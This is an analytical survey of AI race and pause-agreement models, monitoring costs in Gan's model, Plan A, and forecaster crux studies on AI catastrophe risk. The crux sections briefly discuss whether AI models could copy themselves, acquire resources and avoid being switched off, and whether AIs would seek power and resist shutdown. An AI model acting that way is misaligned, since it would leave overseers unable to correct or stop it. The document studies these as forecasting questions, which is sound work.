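| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest case. Whether public information is worse than private information depends on enmity and on µ, the importance of skill. With private information, teams know only their own capability, and a dangerous outcome requires a weak winner. Every team must then be weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ rises. Public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes rare more slowly. Public information is therefore worse when skill matters a lot, but it can be better when skill matters little and enmity is low.

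The same reasoning explains why extra teams sometimes lower the risk. In the last two rows, under private information, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Under public information, it more than doubles the risk, because the top two of five teams are usually closer together.

### Which assumptions reverse the results

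Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this certainty with luck. In their model of two states, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and e is here the mathematical constant, not enmity. The parameter m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20.

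This change can reverse the effect of information. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6, and safer below that. Two states that know they are close gain little from cutting corners if luck will probably decide the race, and a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

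Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either state's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then does less for safety, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. If both states contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, the formula for complete ignorance gives a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety counts, unless safety was already at its maximum.

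Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it for the atomic bomb from how sure scientists were. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily to speed up the work. This fits the model, but the war also became more urgent over those years.

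A second assumption in the original model is that everyone moves once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets two states wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance a level in each period. It can deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e.

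Suppose two states are tied at the second level and learn slowly. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing the race, for an average loss of e/2, where e is enmity. If one keeps trying to deploy the weaker version, each attempt might have a 25 percent chance of ending the race, including a 1 percent chance of disaster. Its total risk of disaster is 1/25, or 4 percent. It therefore prefers to wait if e/2 is below 0.04, or e is below 0.08.

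In the one-move model with public information, a wide gap is safe because the second team gives up. If states can wait and a laggard can win from behind, a wide gap can be dangerous, because a laggard that badly wants to win may deploy a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable technology at less risk. A close race is therefore safer than one with a gap when enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a good chance of working. Otherwise the laggard waits, and catching up adds to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental evidence that being behind leads to unsafe choices.

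Safer technology can also increase the overall risk. In one example with enmity at 0.3, neither state ever deploys its most capable version if each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Further cuts reduce the risk, because the states are already deploying their most capable versions. These results describe the safest equilibrium, so real rivals could do worse.

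In a race among three states, safety depends on their positions as well as their number. Two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either one leader and two laggards or a three-way tie. Enmity has the most consistent effect of any parameter, since raising it does not make the race safer in any of these models.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Rivals could also agree to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries choose between a pause and a race with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and self-interest can lead them to a moratorium. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the danger is high compared with profits, each company would stop if its rivals stopped, but if companies can't observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out for the others to stop first. An agreement therefore requires rivals to know about one another's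 progress, even though that knowledge can also make a race more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring an agreement needs. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × gap in capability

At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap narrows, so it slows down and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

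The six-month and 12-month figures are again the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the follower's research speed and rate of learning to match them. In a simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up implies that learning from the leader provides 94 percent of progress if the lead is four months, but only 58 percent if it is eight.

Now suppose both countries pause. The gap stays the same, but they keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. Because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every 12 months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore catches up faster. If it starts after 12 months, it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and if it starts after 24 months, it needs 5.7. The leader has that long to detect the cheating and respond.

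### What each country gains from complying

Whether the countries keep the agreement depends on payoffs that Gan assumed. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control over advanced AI is worth another 4. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half of the control.

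| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With monitoring, a cheat that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts. If q is the probability of being caught, complying pays when

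2.5 ≥ (1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0

This requires q to be at least 32 percent. Discoveries arrive at random at a rate of m a month, so q over a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Therefore, m × w must be at least 0.383.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is measured in discoveries a month. Neither country will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. The window must therefore last at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. It shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and no agreement can hold after that.

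| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries a month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race.

Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the minimum window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the 12 months available at the start, so no agreement is possible. Halving the cost lowers the minimum to 3.4 months and lets the agreement last until month 31.8, assuming the pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart comes before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

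These conditions make cheating unprofitable, but at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. It is also still an equilibrium for both countries to race, so the model shows when an agreement could hold but not whether the countries would reach one.

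The payoffs for control matter as much as the cost of monitoring. Under the same equations, the agreement would last until about month 30 if sole control were worth 3 instead of 4, and until about month 12 if it were worth 6. At much higher values the effect reverses, because both countries would also pay more for monitoring to keep half of a very large prize. Gan says no evidence guides these values.

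The probabilities of catastrophe are also assumptions, and they are milder than the risks Gan simulates with the model of AI development and safety research. In that simulation, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a three-year mutual pause has a 2.3 percent chance. With those figures in the game, an agreement is impossible at first because a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating by racing. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to race credible, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4.

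Gan also counts cheating as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. But if the follower cheated from the start and nobody noticed for 36 months, the leader would still be first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts, in month 39.6. The calculation therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it to gain a military advantage.

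### Rivals of similar strength

A follower with as much compute as the leader can catch up with a paused leader without using the leader's discoveries. If it is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, because its research capacity keeps growing. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the original follower, so no agreement can hold at the original cost of monitoring. At half that cost an agreement becomes possible, but in the model it can last only about five months.

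If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so monitoring can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. The agreement can last 12.4 months if a cheating country needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it can never start if six months is enough.

Narrowing the gap between rivals could make a race safer but a pause harder to keep. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a close race can be safer than an unequal one because a country that catches up has less reason to deploy AI it doesn't understand. In Gan's model, a country that is close behind needs less time to overtake a rival that has stopped.

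### Plan A's five-year pause

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that both governments would control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side could inspect.

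A five-year pause is far longer than 18.9 months. Extending Gan's equations to a 60-month pause gives a last date of about month 37, even if monitoring costs half as much. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the original figure for the agreement to hold until the restart.

These dates don't apply directly to Plan A, however, because the model assumes that the computing power available to a cheat doubles every six months. Under Plan A, nearly all new chips would go to inspected data centres. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

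If the cheat's research capacity didn't grow at all, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months however long the pause had lasted, so the window would stop shrinking. Plan A therefore depends on how fast hidden research capacity grows, not on the growth of the world's total compute. Inspectors can limit hidden chips, but better algorithms could still make those chips more useful. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects and says that more work on analysing them could help a lot.

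Plan A would also keep the two countries level, since both would raise the permitted capability at the same time. That makes the case of equal rivals more relevant than that of a follower six months behind. Plan A's pause comes at a higher capability than the one in Gan's model, which begins with the Automated Coder. A small lead might be more decisive at that higher capability, but nobody knows how much more.

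Compute that piles up in inspected data centres creates a different danger. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never made a deal. This matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk of extinction from an unrestrained race at 10 percent and expects a shortage of compute to prevent a software explosion, because the deal could remove that shortage. The danger is less important to someone who thinks an unrestrained race would almost certainly end in extinction anyway.

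Plan A addresses this with mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts losing its own. A harsher punishment would reduce the monitoring needed. If a rival caught cheating got 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 percent chance of being caught would be enough to make it comply, and Gan's original agreement could last until about month 30. But the threat works only if a government would carry it out despite the great cost to itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan explains how to make compute visible and vulnerable but lacks procedures for making decisions.

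### What governments can change and what they can only observe

The next table shows how changing one input affects the last month in which the agreement can hold, which is month 18.9 with the original values. The figure for the value of sole control is an added calculation.

| Input | Change | Last month | Can governments change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring | Halved | 31.8 | Yes, by developing better inspection methods |
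| Cost of monitoring | Doubled | Never | Yes |
| Time needed to restart | Two months instead of none | 10.9 | Yes, by preparing in advance |
| Follower's safety research | Verified to match the leader's | 25.5 | Yes, as a term of the agreement |
| Doubling time of compute | Three months instead of six | 10.9 | Partly, through control of chip supplies |
| Value of sole control | 6 instead of 4 | About 12 | Partly, by reducing hostility |
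| Leader's share of control after a race | 55% instead of 50% | 10.8 | Only indirectly |
| Full-speed takeoff | 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 | Not by the terms of a pause |
| Decisive lead between equals | 12 months | 12.4 | Hardly at all |
| Decisive lead between equals | 6 months | Never | Hardly at all |

Gan varied five inputs one at a time, including the rate of learning from the leader and the discount rate, and found that compute growth and the cost of monitoring changed the date most. The length of takeoff, which forecasters study closely, hardly affects it.

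Inputs that governments can change are best compared by how much extra time a given amount of money or political effort would gain. The table doesn't allow that comparison, because nobody has estimated how much money or effort it would take to halve the cost of monitoring. It does show that a slow response can waste much of the benefit of good inspections. A two-month delay in restarting brings the last date forward by eight months, and governments could shorten that delay without new technology or the other country's consent.

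They can also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, through better security for algorithms, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, perhaps with export controls on chips, adds 1.3 months. Controls aimed at a rival might also increase enmity, an effect the model leaves out.

An input that governments can't change is worth studying only if the answer would affect what they do. The decisive lead between equals qualifies because it determines whether governments should sign an agreement at all. Decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which is how reliably a small lead brings victory, also qualifies. Governments can choose to reveal more about their AI programmes, but they would need to know how decisive a small lead is to judge whether openness would make a race safer.

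The case for reducing enmity depends less on such research, since lower enmity never increases the risk in any of the race models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, but they think the importance of skill is largely determined by the technology. Their model does not estimate how much these measures would reduce enmity or what they would require.

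## What divides forecasters, and what evidence would move them

In the models described so far, researchers rank the inputs by calculation. They can also rank variables by asking forecasters which future events would change their minds, and by how much. This method needs no equations, so it can cover questions that nobody knows how to model, such as what goals an AI would develop. But it works only if forecasters can predict how they would react to those events.

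The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

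*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, held in April and May 2023 with 22 people who already disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and had argued their case well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

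Over eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the policy response to AI, not to anything the sceptics had said.

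Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because in a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other had put them.

### Scoring a crux

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Forecasters spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four fuller questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each event C, they gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe, U, if it did. The researchers then calculated the forecast if C did not happen, using the rule that the two possibilities must average out to the present forecast:

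P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

A crux scores well if learning the answer would leave the forecaster much less uncertain, on average, about U. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50 percent. The score is the average percentage by which learning the answer would reduce the entropy of the present forecast. A perfect crux, which settled whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 100 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues call this score the value of information, but unlike the formal value of information, it involves no decision. It is closer to a first-order variance share, with entropy in place of variance.

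The table gives group medians for some of the highest-scoring cruxes. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
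| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

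For both groups, the best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is sensible, since trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason for doing so, but it doesn't identify that reason, so it gives little guidance for research.

Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups. They included whether American economic growth would average 4 percent and whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are deployed. Even participants' own best cruxes would remove only 5.3 percent of the uncertainty for the median concerned person and 9.5 percent for the median sceptic.

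### One crux worked through

The crux that would bring the most pairs of opponents closer together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The researchers calculated the effect for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The median pair had the aliases Blake and Yael.

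| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Learning the answer would move Yael's forecast up by 7.6 points or down by 3.5, an average movement of 4.8 points, and would remove 1.4 percent of Yael's uncertainty. It would move Blake's forecast by less than a hundredth of a point on average.

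To find the expected gap, the researchers combined the two probabilities of the event, using the geometric mean of the odds, into a single figure of 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is 1 point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, apparently because they measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale, as 5.35 percent, and then applied that percentage to the gap in points. Either way, one of the best cruxes in the study would close only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

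Even that small reduction depends on whose probability one uses. Consistent forecasters can't expect to move in a particular direction, because they would already have moved. With Yael's 31.5 percent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15 percent, it falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks a reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does. The effect is much larger for another pair, Riley and Flint, who gave the event 55 percent and 1 percent. Answering the same question would close 23 percent of their disagreement.

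Learning the answer to a question can also widen a disagreement. If the five alignment researchers became less worried, Riley's estimate would fall from 30 to 15 percent, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 34 percent. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both forecasters think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so both expect their disagreement to grow.

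### Conditional trees

In the crux study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, so the results don't show how forecasters would react if several surprising events happened together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a method that can represent such combinations. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on what has happened before it. An expert might name an important event for 2030, then say what would matter most by 2050 if it happened and what would matter most if it didn't.

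Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to score the questions much as in the crux study. On average, a question from the trees with a 2030 deadline was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This improvement was measured only for superforecasters, and the crux study found that events that would change sceptics' forecasts often wouldn't change those of the concerned group, and vice versa.

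Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the four most informative indicators, along with whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The indicators include whether revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030, and whether, by 2050, a developer shuts down an AI for seeking power.

### Can people predict their own updates?

The crux study contains some discouraging evidence on this. The forecasters answered the METR question in a ten-minute and a one-hour version with almost the same wording. The concerned group's median probability for the event was 40 percent in the short version and 25 percent in the long one. The forecasters also answered two versions of a question about whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The concerned group's median risk of existential catastrophe without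 such incidents was 23 percent in both versions. With the incidents, it rose to 37 percent in one version and fell to 17 percent in the other, although both described much the same event.

The gap between the two medians also shrank more than the cruxes would suggest. It narrowed by about 5 points in eight weeks, roughly four times the narrowing expected from the METR question by 2030. Either the list of cruxes omitted much of what changes people's minds, or forecasts drift by several points anyway.

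With 11 people on each side, chance could reorder most of the ranking. Only a few questions, including the concerned group's top ones, kept their places when Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for this. The wording of the questions also mattered. Both groups considered it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, but a question about published examples of this scored zero because several people thought such examples would be easy to produce.

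A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate what an event causes. Someone may expect more danger in a world where governments regulate AI strictly, because something alarming probably prompted the rules, but still think the rules would help. A government therefore can't use these scores to choose a policy, even if every forecaster answered perfectly.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes the more basic objection that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so a shared list of questions can miss their disagreement altogether. Forecasters can also disagree about both how likely an event is and what it would imply about risk. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. But a better growth forecast would not settle whether such growth would be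 a sign of higher or lower risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought higher, eight thought lower, and four thought neither. Some saw it as evidence of dangerously powerful AI, others as evidence that people had kept powerful AI under control.

### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes stay open until 2030 unless they resolve "yes" earlier, so a "no" can come only at the deadline. The METR question was expected to narrow the gap mainly through a "no" that made the concerned group less worried, so most of its effect could not have appeared yet. People may also disagree about what counts as a "yes". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether an AI would count as copying itself if it merely restarted after one copy was switched off, or whether it would have to break into secure computer clusters.

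One crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, which the concerned group gave a 10 percent chance and the sceptics 20 percent. AI has since helped solve some open problems, so on any ordinary reading the event has happened. By their own forecasts, this should hardly have changed either group's estimate of the risk. The concerned group's median estimate was 20 percent if it happened and 24 percent if it didn't, and the sceptics' was 0.12 and 0.10 percent respectively.

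Another crux was AI's skill at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI in May 2026 as approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast but still far behind the site's professional forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a separate panel that began in 2025, so it can't show whether the original 22 moved as they had predicted. It does show that experts and superforecasters now expect similar dates. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did. They predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. AI systems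 reached that standard in 2025.

Forecasters who expect highly capable AI at similar dates can still disagree about its risks. Even in 2023, the sceptics thought there was a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains of thinking by 2100, and the concerned group put the chance at 88 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics doubted that AI would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, and thought that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI.

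### RAND's three cruxes

In their RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) look for the cruxes behind forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use the term mainly for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

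| Crux | Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will scaling up present methods be enough for AGI? | How models from training runs of $10 billion or more handle unfamiliar problems |
| Diffusion | How fast would AGI change the economy? | How deeply businesses adopt AI, and measured productivity |
| Takeoff | How fast would AI improve after matching people? | The share of AI research that AI does |

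Sarma and colleagues report rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, on which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85 percent by February. That favours early dates for AGI, but it doesn't show that scaling is enough to get there. Kaplan attributes recent progress mostly to better algorithms, so AGI could come early even if scaling isn't enough.

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will spread through the economy and raise productivity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but American factories became more productive only two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. User numbers may be a poor measure of productivity. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Sarma and colleagues doubt that today's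 data can settle the question, because AGI might overcome obstacles that hold back present systems.

The evidence on takeoff is mostly inside AI companies, which have reasons to emphasise how much their systems contribute.

RAND's three cruxes are all about when AI advances and how fast. The sceptics and the concerned group were divided over whether AI would have dangerous goals and whether people could contain it, which none of the cruxes cover. Resolving the cruxes could therefore bring forecasts of AGI much closer together but leave much of the disagreement about catastrophe in place.

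### How a definition moves a date by 69 years

The review's clearest example of how definitions affect forecasts is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when machines would be able to do every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
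|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The site's own, less demanding test of AGI | About 2033 |

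The median forecast differed by 69 years depending on which question was asked, while the forecast date for AI being able to do every task changed by 13 years over a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could also do every occupation, and the date for full automation should be no later than the date for the first milestone. Sarma and colleagues explain the difference in their summary by saying that full automation also requires AI to be deployed across the economy. Elsewhere, the review describes it as an effect of framing, which fits the survey's instructions better. Perhaps people who picture whole jobs think of difficulties that they overlook when they picture tasks.

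Such slips are easy to make. The review itself defines the earlier milestone inconsistently, once as outperforming people at every task and once as doing most professions as well as a typical person. Anyone who uses a survey median in a strategic model needs to check the wording of the question as well as the date.

### Models nobody has validated

No forecast of AGI can be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They also find that most of the influential models come from single teams or individuals, and that nobody has systematically reproduced the results, looked for coding errors or tested other assumptions. Volunteers have done some of this work, including the physicist who examined the model behind *AI 2027* and the critic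 who examined Davidson's code. Both found important problems, which suggests such checks are worth funding.

The review rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. It also rates the general shift towards earlier dates highly, because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. That rating may be too high, because the forecasters read one another's work and watch the same trends, and the review itself warns that their errors may be correlated.

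Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to plan for a range of scenarios, including a very early AGI, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. This resembles robust decision making, but without the simulations. Some measures, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems, would be useful whenever AGI arrived. Governments should set security measures according to what AI can do in tests, before companies release it. Help for workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs, provided governments have already built the programmes.

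They also want explicit triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little each time.

A trigger for reassessment needs careful wording. The review cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50 percent success. If horizons were already 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks, as Redwood Research later estimated, Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks was about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The software trigger would then have been met for easily checked projects, but not for others, before RAND published it.
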